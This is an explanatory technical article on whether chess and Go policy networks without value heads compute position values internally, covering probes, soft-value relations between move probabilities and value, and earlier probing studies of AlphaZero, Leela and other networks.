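# Recovering position value estimates from policy networks without value heads

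## Policy networks, position value and probes

A policy network is a neural network that takes a position in a game and outputs a probability for each legal move. Chess and Go programs use policy networks to choose moves, and researchers also train them to predict the moves of human players. The output doesn't include an estimate of who is winning. Many programs get that estimate from a value head, an extra output layer trained to predict the value of the position, which is usually defined as the result of the game. A network without a value head may still compute some estimate of who is winning in its inner layers when it calculates move probabilities.

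One proposal for finding the value estimate is to fit a small model, called a probe, to the policy network's activations, and to require that its output for a position be consistent with its outputs for the positions one move later. There is little direct evidence that this works. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried a related method on networks that play the video game Pong. No published study seems to have fitted a probe of this kind to a chess policy network and checked its values against game results.

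A policy network's move probabilities do not directly show how good a position is. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen from h3, supported by a bishop. A network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, assigned 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7, 28.8% to the checkmate and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7.

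These numbers only rank White's options. The same three percentages could come from a position in which White is lost and all three captures only delay defeat. A value estimate would add one number for the whole position, which here should be near the top of the scale.

### Value depends on who plays on

The value of a position is the expected result of the game from that point, with a loss counted as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. If a player wins 50% of games from a position, draws 30% and loses 20%, the position's value for that player is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A dead draw and a volatile position with equal winning chances for both sides both have a value of 0, so the value doesn't show how likely a draw is.

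An expected result also needs players, and the definition is incomplete until someone names them. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, keep two versions apart. The first is the value for a given policy *p*, that is, for a given way of choosing moves:

$$v^p(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,z \mid \text{the game starts from } s \text{ and both sides choose moves by } p\,]$$

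where *s* is the position and *z* the final result. The other is $v^*(s)$, the result under perfect play by both sides. Nobody can compute $v^*$ for most chess or Go positions, so AlphaGo's designers estimated $v^p$ for their strongest policy network and used it as a stand-in.

In the position with the mate on h7, White's value under perfect play is exactly +1. If both players instead draw their moves at random from the network's probabilities, White mates at once in 28.8% of games, and the value also depends on how the other games end. If those were all drawn, the position would be worth only 0.29. A player who always takes the network's top choice would play the pawn capture instead of this mate.

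In real games, too, an engine's value for a position can differ from the position's value under another program's play. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained chess networks on the evaluations of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. Several winning moves often fell into the same top bracket of predicted value, and their program then switched between plans, so it sometimes drew or even lost positions that Stockfish scored as a 100% win. They had to add a patch that consulted Stockfish in such positions.

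A position has yet another value when humans play it out. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compares AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only by playing itself, with a network of the same design trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero beat the human-trained network within its first 24 hours of training, but the human-trained network was better at predicting the results of games between human professionals. The phrase "the value of a position" therefore needs care. If a policy network does contain a value estimate, it could be of any of these values, or a rough blend of them.

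Values here are given from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Before the capture on h7 it is White's turn, and the value under perfect play is +1. After the capture it is Black's turn, Black is checkmated, and the value is −1. The sign flips with every move even though the same player is still winning. One of the programs that Ruoss and colleagues built evaluates every successor position (a position one legal move away), where it is the opponent's turn, and picks the one with the worst value for the opponent.

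Other work scores positions from a fixed side. *UniMaia* (2026), which adapts a Leela network to human play, scores a White win as +1 and a Black win as −1 regardless of who is to move. The two conventions are easy to mix up in code. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) flips the board so that its networks always receive it from the mover's side. If a probe on such a network is meant to predict value from the mover's side but is trained on scores from White's side, every decisive score with Black to move will have the wrong sign.

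### Activations and probes

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers that the inner layers produce for a given input are the network's activations. They change with every position, whereas the weights, which determine how each layer combines its inputs, stay fixed after training.

A linear probe is about the simplest instrument for reading something out of activations. It multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds a constant:

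$$\hat v = w \cdot a + b$$

Here *a* is the list of activations and $\hat v$ is the probe's estimate. Training fits only *w* and *b*, and the network stays frozen. With 512 activations, the probe has 513 adjustable numbers. It is kept small because a large probe could learn to evaluate chess positions by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used linear probes on a network that learns only to predict the next character in chess games written as plain text, and never receives the board as input. From the 512 activations of one layer, the probes identified the contents of each square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 74.7% on a network with random weights. Much of the score therefore comes from regularities in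 the task, and only the difference between the two figures can be attributed to training.

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) notes that probing is correlational. A probe can extract information that plays no part in the choice of a move, so even a large difference does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. Karvonen therefore altered the activations along the directions his probes had found. In most cases, the network's moves changed to suit the board that the altered activations represented.

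Karvonen's probes are labelled, meaning that he fitted their weights until the outputs matched the known contents of every square. A labelled probe for value would likewise use known answers, such as engine evaluations or game results. A label-free probe is fitted without answers, using only constraints on how its outputs relate to each other, for instance that they change sign in the right way from one player's turn to the next. Contrast-consistent search, a method first developed for language models, fits a probe this way using pairs of inputs whose answers must be consistent with each other.

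A probe trained with labels may compute a decent evaluation from features such as the piece count, even if the network never combines those features itself. Without labels, a probe may find some other quantity that happens to meet the constraints, but it might also work where nobody knows the correct values.

### Three kinds of network

How a policy network was trained determines whether finding a value estimate inside it would be a discovery, and it is easy to choose the wrong network to study.

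The clearest cases are networks that never had a value head. Karvonen's text predictor is one. Another is AlphaGo's first policy network, which had 13 layers and was trained on 30 million positions to predict expert Go players' moves. It predicted them correctly 57% of the time. Ruoss and colleagues trained three versions of a chess network: one to predict the value of a position, one to predict the value of each move, and one to predict only Stockfish's top move. The last version outputs only move probabilities. Its training data still reflected value indirectly, because Stockfish chooses its top move by comparing evaluations, but the network never received those evaluations.

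Some networks that predict human moves do have value heads. The best-known family is Maia, which *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced to predict the move a human will play rather than the best move. Maia took its network design from AlphaZero, the chess-playing relative of AlphaGo Zero, and used only the policy output for its predictions. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) includes a head that predicts the result of the game, and describes the pairing of policy and value heads as inherited from earlier work. *Maia-3* (Monroe and colleagues) does the same, so neither Maia-2 nor Maia-3 is an example of a network without a value head.

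In some agents, such as AlphaGo, separate networks produce the policy and the value estimate. AlphaGo's designers improved the policy network by having it play games and making the moves from won games more likely, then trained a second network to predict the winner. Game results therefore influenced the policy network, but it was never trained to predict them. Dumas and colleagues also worked mostly with a Pong agent whose two networks were separate. The separation is a little less strict there because the value network's estimates affect how strongly training reinforces each action, but the error in those estimates never adjusts the policy network's weights.

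Leela Chess Zero is a different matter. Its networks have a shared trunk: a stack of layers that the policy head and the value head both read from, and that both train. The design goes back to AlphaGo Zero, whose training minimises one combined quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is the mismatch between the network's move probabilities *p* and the search probabilities π, and the third penalizes large weights θ. Because the terms are added together, training on errors in the predicted result also adjusts the trunk.

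Silver and colleagues trained separate policy and value networks, and a single network combining the two, on the same self-play games. The combined network predicted moves slightly less accurately but game results more accurately, and its playing strength was roughly 600 Elo points higher (a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four). They attributed the gain partly to faster computation but mainly to the "common representation" that training on both tasks forces the network to learn.

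Current Leela networks follow the same plan. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes BT4, which Lin and colleagues analyzed. Its policy head is trained to match the visit counts of a search, and its value head is trained on wins, draws and losses. In a smaller Leela network, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the policy head, the value head and a third head that predicts the remaining length of the game all take the same final activations as input. The value head in *Chessformer* is also small. It averages over the squares and applies two modest layers, so the trunk has to compute most of the evaluation beforehand.

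Ignoring Leela's value head and looking only at its moves does not change the trunk, which was trained with that head. Lin and colleagues found a feature in BT4's last layer that is active on positions with a predicted value above 0.8, and it was correct in 89.9% of the sampled cases. The result is interesting but expected, since that layer feeds a value head. Such a network is useful for checking that a probing method works, but it cannot settle whether learning to choose moves is enough by itself to make a network estimate who is winning. Testing that requires a network without a value head, or a policy network trained separately from its value network.

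### Why look for it, and why in chess

Dumas and colleagues studied this problem because they were interested in how networks plan. A network that searches through possible actions presumably needs some measure of how good the outcomes are, and finding that measure would be a first step towards finding the search and its goal. They hoped that researchers could eventually redirect such a search to a different goal without loss of skill. Their premise that a policy network probably needs some internal representation of value to act is plausible but unproven. Choosing a move only requires comparing moves, which a network could do from learned patterns without estimating the value of the position.

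Another, simpler reason to look for value estimates is that many systems output actions but no forecast of how those actions will turn out. If such a system computes a forecast internally, a reliable way to read it would show the outcome it predicts in cases where nobody can look up the right answer.

Chess is convenient for testing value probes because game results and engine evaluations are available. Lichess publishes its games with their results. For their ChessBench dataset, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate about 530 million positions from 10 million of these games, at 50 milliseconds per position. They converted the engine's scores, given in hundredths of a pawn, to winning percentages with a standard formula. A one-pawn advantage converts to 59%, or about 0.18 on a scale from −1 to +1. A researcher can fit a probe without any of this data, then use the data only to test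 it.

Estimates of position value can be checked against several different references. Stockfish's scores approximate the value under very strong play, and the Lichess results reflect human play at the skill of the people involved. To measure the value under the network's own play, the network has to play the games out.

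## What move probabilities alone say about value

A player in check sometimes has only one legal move. A policy network must give that move a probability of 100%, whether it leads to a won position or only delays mate by a turn, so the output doesn't indicate who is winning. When there are several legal moves, the probabilities can indicate how much better one move is than another if the network chooses moves in a particular way.

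### Why the level of the logits is free

The last layer of a policy network produces one number for each legal move, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $l_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Adding the same constant *c* to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by $e^c$, which cancels. Logits of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 103 and 101.

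Training on moves does not determine the additive constant in a position's logits. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct move, so it depends on the logits only through the probabilities. The gradient of this loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the gradients sum to zero, and the loss never pushes all the logits of a position up or down together. Their average may still drift as the weights change, but the loss doesn't tie it to value.

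Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, note the same free parameter in language models. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better If You Treat It as an Energy-Based One* (2022) introduces a training method that uses this parameter to define an energy. A chess programmer could use it to store value in the same way, but that would amount to adding a value head. In a network trained only on moves, the parameter might happen to correlate with value. Anyone with labelled positions could easily check this, though a second training run might not reproduce the correlation.

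### From probabilities to differences in value

Getting values out of probabilities requires an assumption about how the player turns values into probabilities. A player who cared only about the result would always play the best move, and the probabilities would be 100% and 0% however small the difference. A common assumption in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward) is that the player maximises the expected result plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The bonus is a weight τ, often called the temperature, times the entropy of the move probabilities:

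$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one move has all the probability and highest when all moves are equally likely.

Let $q_i$ be the value of move *i* to the player who makes it. The probabilities that maximise $\sum_i p_i q_i + \tau H(p)$ are

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/\tau}}$$

so the move values divided by τ act as logits. The maximum itself, with the bonus included, is the position's soft value, $V(s) = \tau \ln \sum_j e^{q_j/\tau}$. Taking logarithms of the formula for $p_i$ then gives $V(s) = q_i - \tau \ln p_i$ for every move.

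Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved this relation for a single player. In their setting a move's value is its immediate reward *r* plus the value of the next state *s′*. Without discounting of later rewards, the relation is

$$V(s) = r + V(s') - \tau \ln p(\text{move})$$

It holds for bad moves as well as good ones. A bad move leads to a lower $V(s')$, but it also has a lower probability, which raises the term $-\tau \ln p$ by exactly the same amount.

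The step to two players is a derivation, not an experimental finding. In chess there is no reward until the game ends, and after each move it is the opponent's turn, so the value of a move to the mover is $-V(s')$. Substituting this gives

$$V(s) = -V(s') - \tau \ln p(\text{move})$$

The value $V(s')$ includes the opponent's entropy bonus, and the minus sign counts that bonus against the mover. *Relu and softplus neural nets as zero-sum turn-based games* (2025) gives the standard equations for alternating-turn games, in which the value is a maximum over moves on one player's turn and a minimum on the other's. From the mover's view, both are a maximum of $-V(s')$ over moves, and the entropy bonus softens that maximum. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study games in which both players move at once, and also add each player's entropy to that player's score and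 subtract it from the other's.

Suppose now that a position has two legal moves, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and that τ is 0.1. The difference between their values is $\tau \ln(0.9/0.1)$, or 0.22. Any pair of values that far apart produces the same probabilities:

| | Value of A (90%) | Value of B (10%) | Soft value of the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mover is winning | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
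| Mover is losing | −0.68 | −0.90 | −0.67 |

The output shows that A is better than B, and by how much if τ is known, but not which row of the table applies. The shape of the distribution doesn't identify the row either, because the probabilities can be equal whether every move wins or every move loses.

Soft value also differs from the expected result because it includes the bonuses. With 30 equally good moves and τ at 0.1, the bonus for a single turn is 0.34, which is large on a scale from −1 to +1. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) proves that the bonus weight limits how far the equilibrium of a game with entropy bonuses can be from the original equilibrium, so the distortion shrinks with τ. In a long chess game, though, bonuses accumulate over many turns, and the two players' bonuses only partly offset each other.

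There is a way to avoid them. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, a training method for language models, use the ordinary expected reward instead of the soft value, at the price of a correction term. The same change in chess means assuming that each player weighs moves by their expected results alone, and the relation becomes

$$v(s) = -v(s') - \tau \ln p(\text{move}) - \tau H(p)$$

With the numbers in the table, the expected result is 0.88 in the winning position and −0.70 in the losing one. The correction takes almost no extra computation, because the entropy can be calculated from the move distribution the network already outputs, but it does not recover the missing level.

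### Following moves to the end of the game

A move that ends the game fixes the absolute level of the value estimate, because its outcome is known. In the position from Lin and colleagues, where White can mate on h7, the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8%. Checkmate is worth −1 to the mated side and therefore 1 to White, so with τ at 0.1 White's soft value is $1 - 0.1 \ln 0.288$, or 1.12. The excess over 1 is White's entropy bonus.

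Positions further from the end need a chain. Nachum and colleagues showed that their one-step relation extends to any sequence of actions, good or bad. Applying the two-player relation repeatedly over *n* moves gives

$$V(s_0) = (-1)^n V(s_n) - \tau\left(\ln p_0 - \ln p_1 + \ln p_2 - \dots\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of the first move, $p_1$ that of the reply, and so on. Suppose White plays a move with probability 0.4, Black replies with a blunder that had probability 0.05, and White mates with a move that had probability 0.9. Working backwards with τ at 0.1, White's soft value just before the mate is 1.01. Before Black's blunder, Black's soft value is −0.71. At the start, White's is 0.80. The blunder's low probability pulls the starting value down, as it should, because White was less clearly winning before Black went wrong.

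In principle, move probabilities and the rules of chess are enough to recover the value of every position, but in practice the errors add up. If the network's probability for each move is off by a factor of about 1.6, each logarithm is off by 0.5. Over 80 moves (40 by each side), independent errors of that size would typically add up to about 0.45 on the value scale. If they all favoured the same player, the total would be 4, twice the width of the scale. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) derives similar error growth for text generation guided by approximate values. In its example, there are three possible tokens (units of text), and the value estimate is slightly too high whenever the latest token is one particular letter. The distribution of finished texts then moves away from the correct one at least in proportion to the square root of the text's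 length, until the two have little in common. The paper also shows that errors do not build up this way if the estimates at different steps are exactly consistent with each other.

Chains can also test the assumption they rest on, because if it holds, every line of play from a position must give the same starting value. Suppose that in the position above, White has another move with probability 0.3, and Black has a reply with probability 0.6 that ends the game in a draw. This line gives a starting value of 0.07, while the line that ends in mate gives 0.80. If τ is known to be 0.1, a disagreement that large would show that the network's probabilities don't come from a player of the assumed kind. If τ is unknown, setting it to 0.37 makes both starting values 0.26. Two lines are therefore only enough to estimate the value and τ together, and testing the assumption requires a third.

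Nachum and colleagues also proved the converse for a single player. If a set of values satisfies the relation for every state and action, the policy must be optimal for the entropy-regularised objective and the values must be correct. Complete agreement between lines would therefore be strong evidence of both, though nobody can check more than a sample of lines.

In chess, a version of the test works without the end of the game or the value of τ. The openings 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Nc3 and 1.Nc3 Nf6 2.Nf3 reach the same position. Because both sequences start and end at the same values, their alternating sums of log probabilities must be equal, and τ cancels as long as it is the same throughout. Equivalently, the product of White's two probabilities divided by Black's one must be the same for both sequences. Suppose a network gives the moves of the first sequence 20%, 50% and 10%, for a ratio of 0.04.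 If it gives the first two moves of the second sequence 2% and 40%, it would have to give the last one 80%. This test follows from the algebra of the soft relation alone, and running it on a real network would take only a few lines of code.

### How closely real networks fit

Few chess networks were trained to maximise results plus an entropy bonus, so for most the relation is at best approximate. Its accuracy depends on where the training moves came from.

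Leela's networks learn to predict how often a search visited each move. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, analysed the search that AlphaZero uses and found that its visit shares approximate the solution of a similar problem. The search in effect maximises the expected value of the move minus a penalty for departing from the network's existing probabilities. The solution is

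$$\bar\pi_i = \frac{\lambda\, p_i}{\alpha - q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the network's probability for move *i* before the search, $q_i$ is the search's estimate of the move's value, λ is the weight of the penalty, and α is whatever number makes the shares sum to 1. Adding a constant to every $q_i$ raises α by the same constant and leaves the shares unchanged, so the search target loses the level just as softmax does.

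Value differences between moves also depart from the logarithmic relation. If two moves start at 50% each and end with 60% and 40% of the visits, the implied difference is 0.42λ, close to the logarithmic figure of 0.41λ. If they end with 90% and 10%, it is 4.4λ, twice the logarithmic figure. The weight λ shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. With 30 legal moves and the search's exploration constant set to 1, it falls from 0.077 after 100 visits to 0.034 after 800. Someone who has only the finished network knows neither λ nor the earlier probabilities from which each search started.

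Rare moves are a particular problem. Under simplifying assumptions, Grill and colleagues bound the gap between the actual visit shares and the formula at 3.5 percentage points for 30 moves and 800 visits. An error that size hardly matters for a move at 60%, but a move that should be at 1% could be at 4%, and its logarithm would be off by 1.4. Chains that pass through blunders depend on these small probabilities.

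In the position with mate on h7, a real network violates the version of the relation that uses expected results. No move can have an expected result above +1, so the mate should be at least as likely as any other move, whatever the value of τ, but the network ranked the pawn capture on g7 above it. The soft-value version is consistent with this ranking, but only because it lets White gain by prolonging a won game to collect more bonuses. A single position, chosen because it is interesting, is little evidence of how often such violations occur.

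Ruoss and colleagues' network that predicts Stockfish's top move was trained on targets that give that move 100% and every other move 0%, as if τ were zero. Any spread in its output reflects uncertainty about which move Stockfish would choose. If a position has two equally good moves and Stockfish reliably picks one of them, a well-trained network will give that move nearly all the probability, and the relation would wrongly imply a large difference in value.

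For networks trained on human moves, the softmax assumption has some support, since softmax models often fit human behaviour in experiments better than perfect rationality does. But the temperature, τ, is unknown. Virk and colleagues show that choices depend only on the ratio of values to τ, so a careful player with little at stake looks the same as a careless player with a lot at stake. For example, move probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 imply a value difference of 0.22 if τ is 0.1, but 0.66 if τ is 0.3. Virk and colleagues treat this unknown scale as a separate problem from the unknown constant, and resolve it by assuming that the overall size of the payoffs is known. When they deliberately set that size wrong, by factors from 0.1 to 10, the relative sizes of the recovered payoffs stayed accurate. In chess, the known results of finished games could set the scale.

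That remedy assumes a single temperature, but a network trained on many people's games mixes players of different strength. Suppose half the players have a temperature of 0.05 and half a temperature of 0.5. When the better of two moves is ahead by 0.22, the mixed population plays it 80% of the time, as a single player with a temperature of 0.16 would. When it is ahead by 0.66, they play it 89% of the time, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.31. No single value of τ fits both positions. Training on a narrow band of ratings, as the original Maia networks do, reduces the mixing but can't remove it, because the same person plays more carelessly when short of time. People also overlook strong moves that are hard to see, so the relation would wrongly give a low value to a brilliant quiet move that few players find.

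### The same relation in language models

Several recent papers apply this mathematics to language models, treating the text so far as the position and the next token as the move. Rafailov and colleagues show that the logits of any language model are the optimal soft move values for some reward function. This claim is limited because the reward for a piece of text is unknown and can be adjusted to offset any constant added to the logits. In chess the rules fix the reward, so the relation can be tested and found false. When Rafailov and colleagues sum the relation over a whole answer, the value of the prompt remains as an unknown term. It cancels when they compare two answers to the same prompt, but not when they compare answers to different prompts. Similarly, move probabilities allow a comparison of two moves from the same position but not of two positions.

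Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, find the same term in models trained to imitate example answers. The log-probabilities of the remaining tokens add up to the remaining reward minus the value of the text so far, and they design their training method to avoid estimating that value. *LC-ERD* (2026) makes the stronger claim that ordinary next-token training makes a model's logits equivalent to soft move values, from which the value of the text would follow directly. The equivalence holds only for a particular choice of the constant that softmax discards, and next-token training doesn't determine that constant.

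Kang and colleagues recover a level by using outside information, estimating a prompt's value from the average score of eight sampled answers. They add up corrected log-probability ratios token by token and train the model so that the total matches the final score. On four mathematics benchmarks, their model averaged 39.5%, against 37.4% for a standard method that gives every token in an answer the same credit. They ran each setting once, on one 4-billion-parameter model, and the benchmarks measure how well the model solves problems, not how accurate its implied values are.

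## Checking with labels that value can be read from the activations

A label-free probe can find value only if the activations contain it in a form the probe can read. In chess, researchers can check this first by training a probe at each layer with engine scores or game results as labels. If these probes predict the values of new positions no better than simple baselines, a label-free search is unlikely to find value. Even if they do better, a label-free search can still find some other quantity instead.

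### What to compare the probe with

Researchers often score such a probe by r², the share of the variation in the labels that its predictions account for. A probe that predicts every label exactly scores 1, and one that always outputs the average label scores 0. When the labels are game results, even a probe that outputs the true value of every position scores well below 1. Suppose the true values of the test positions have a variance of 0.25, and individual results scatter around those values with a variance of 0.5. The probe's r² would be 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. Engine scores avoid this noise, but they describe strong play, which may not be what the network learned.

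A high r² isn't enough either, because the board alone contains everything needed to work out the value. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that a network's layers can't create information about the position, but can only lose it or make it easier to extract. A probe therefore measures how easy the network has made it to read the value, and its r² needs a baseline for comparison.

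One baseline is a linear probe on the raw board. Chess networks typically receive the position as a grid of ones and zeros for each type of piece, so this probe can add up nine points for each queen, five for each rook and so on. Since the side with more material usually wins, it will predict results fairly well. A probe on the activations has to predict them better than this to show that it has found something the network computed.

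The other is an untrained network of the same design. Its random weights also mix the input into thousands of new combinations, some of which may happen to help a probe. How much they help depends on the input. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues, 2021) found this with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object. The networks had an action output and a value output on a shared base. Some received camera images, and others received short codes that a separate model had produced by compressing the images. In an untrained network, states with similar rewards already lay close together if the input was codes, but not if it was images. A chessboard with every piece already identified is more like the codes, so a probe may also score fairly well on an untrained chess network.

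### Evaluation in AlphaZero's layers

The main evidence that a probe can read evaluations from a chess network comes from AlphaZero, which has a policy head and a value head on a shared trunk of 20 blocks. Each block outputs 16,384 activations. McGrath and colleagues took 100,000 human games from the ChessBase archive, removed duplicate positions, and drew 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 each for validation and testing. Their labels were Stockfish 8's evaluation function, its components, such as material, mobility, king safety and threats, and 116 chess concepts of their own.

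Their probes were linear, and sparse because the fitting procedure penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero. They fitted a separate probe for every concept at every block, and repeated this for many copies of the network saved during a training run of a million steps. To check that the probes couldn't fit arbitrary targets, they also trained some on random numbers.

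For Stockfish's total evaluation, r² was very low early in training and began to climb after about 16,000 steps. By step 64,000, it exceeded 0.75 for a probe on the activations after 10 blocks, and it levelled off at around step 128,000. An r² of 0.75 means that the probe's typical error is half the typical spread of the scores. A second training run gave similar results.

The components behaved differently from the total. In well-trained networks, threats and the difference in piece count were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses them for further calculations and then discards them or stores them in a more complicated form. But whether the opponent was threatening mate became steadily easier to read towards the end of the network. Probing only the last layer would miss part of this, so a search for value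 has to cover every layer.

The sparsity penalty makes the comparison with the raw board less informative. To count material from the raw board, a probe needs a weight for nearly every combination of piece and square, and the penalty discourages using so many. The difference in piece count became readable only after training, even though it is a simple sum over the input. Part of the rise in r² for the total evaluation could therefore come from the trained network representing material in a few activations that a sparse probe can use. A fairer baseline for value would be an unpenalised probe on the raw board, or a material count.

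The probe's biggest errors also reveal a problem with the labels. McGrath and colleagues examined the most extreme errors of the probe on block 10. In all 12 cases where its estimate was much better for White than Stockfish's, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for such captures because Stockfish's search plays them out, so the probe may well have been closer than the label to the real value in these positions. Labels for a value probe should therefore come from a full engine search, as the labels collected by Ruoss and colleagues do.

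AlphaZero has a value head, though, so like Leela it can't show whether training on moves alone would produce a readable evaluation.

### Probes of other chess networks

Karvonen's text predictor is a much better test case because it had no value head and never trained on evaluations. But he probed it for the contents of squares and the players' ratings, not for value or the game result. Rating is the closer analogy to value, since the network never receives it and has to infer it from the moves. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% on a network with random weights. Apparently the network had learned to estimate skill because this helps predict the next move. It could have learned to estimate value for the same reason, since people who are losing often play differently from people who are winning, but that remains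 a guess until someone fits a probe for value.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a 270-million-parameter network by Ruoss and colleagues for six strategic concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre. They used 1,500 positions from a test suite and 240 positions that they had experts label from Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions. On ordinary chess, the best probes reached about 85% accuracy in early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the later layers drift away from human ways of thinking. The drop would fit equally well with the explanation McGrath and colleagues gave for AlphaZero, that later layers no longer need some intermediate results. The main results also lack a comparison with an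 untrained network.

Lomasov and colleagues describe this network's output as move probabilities, but they feed it a move together with the position, which matches the version that Ruoss and colleagues trained to predict each move's value. *Beyond Search-Imitation* also describes the network as trained on Stockfish's move values.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026, *Playing Dumb*) probed Maia-2, which predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. They tested for 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, but value was not one of them. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average.

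| Network | Trained on values or results? | What the probes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (McGrath and colleagues) | Yes, through a value head | Stockfish's evaluation, its components and other concepts |
| Text predictor (Karvonen) | No | Contents of squares, player rating |
| 270-million-parameter transformer (Lomasov and colleagues) | Yes, on the values of moves | Six strategic concepts |
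| Maia-2 (Jiao and colleagues) | Yes, through a head that predicts results | 172 chess concepts |

Nobody seems to have published a labelled value probe on a chess network trained only on moves, which is the most relevant test here. Dumas and colleagues fitted a labelled probe to their Pong agents as a baseline, but Pong is a much simpler game. The chess experiment would not be difficult, and could use Karvonen's networks or the version of Ruoss and colleagues' network that learned only Stockfish's top move.

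### Does choosing good moves require evaluating positions?

Without that experiment, expectations depend on whether a network must estimate who is winning to choose good moves. Usually it only has to rank the moves, but there are exceptions, such as when White can force a draw by perpetual check. The draw is worth exactly 0, so White should take it only if every other move is worth less than 0. To predict good moves in such positions, a network has to estimate, at least roughly, whether the alternatives are worth more or less than 0. But these positions are uncommon, and a crude cue such as being behind in material might be enough for most of them.

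Researchers also dispute whether chess networks look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a 15-layer Leela network whose policy and value heads share a trunk. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker Leela network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives mate on h4.

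Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the squares can be tested one by one. Jenner and colleagues did this with activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle, but replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from a slightly altered board on which a different move was best. Patching the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the largest effect among the other squares averaged 0.55.

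Jenner and colleagues also found a component that seems to carry information from the square where the later move lands back to the square where the first move lands. Setting a single number in it to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the landing square of the player's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

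*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer puzzles. Cruz found effects up to the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, although the probe's accuracy for that move was low. He also examined 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. When he disrupted the squares that one line depended on, the network often switched to the other, which suggests that it had represented both.

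These measurements leave room to doubt that the network calculates. Over millions of games it could have learned patterns that span several moves, such as a knight sacrifice on g6 that clears the way for a rook on the h-file. That pattern only works if the rook can reach h4, so a network that recognises it has to store something about h4. Patching that square would then change the output, and a probe could read the later move, even if the network never works through the line step by step.

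A general procedure for looking ahead should carry over to unfamiliar positions, while learned patterns would need many examples of each kind. Some of the evidence favours patterns. Cruz found that the component that mattered most in puzzles where the opponent captures on the first move's landing square mattered much less in other kinds of puzzle. Lomasov and colleagues report that the Ruoss network, which is not Leela's, is rated 2750 in ordinary chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960. Both explanations could also be true, since Jenner and colleagues claim only that look-ahead plays a part in some hard positions, which they had selected for that purpose.

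Even clear evidence of look-ahead would not show that a network represents value, because it could represent the later moves of a winning line, and use them to favour the first move, without representing how good the position is. The design of Leela's policy head may encourage this. It computes each move's score only from the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it goes to. Lin and colleagues, who approximated Leela's layers with sparser ones that are easier to interpret, found parallel reasoning in Leela that fits this design. A network with such a policy head and no value head might therefore hold many separate estimates for moves, spread over the board, and no single estimate for the position. A probe that averages the activations over all squares could easily miss these separate estimates.

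### When the value head and the policy disagree

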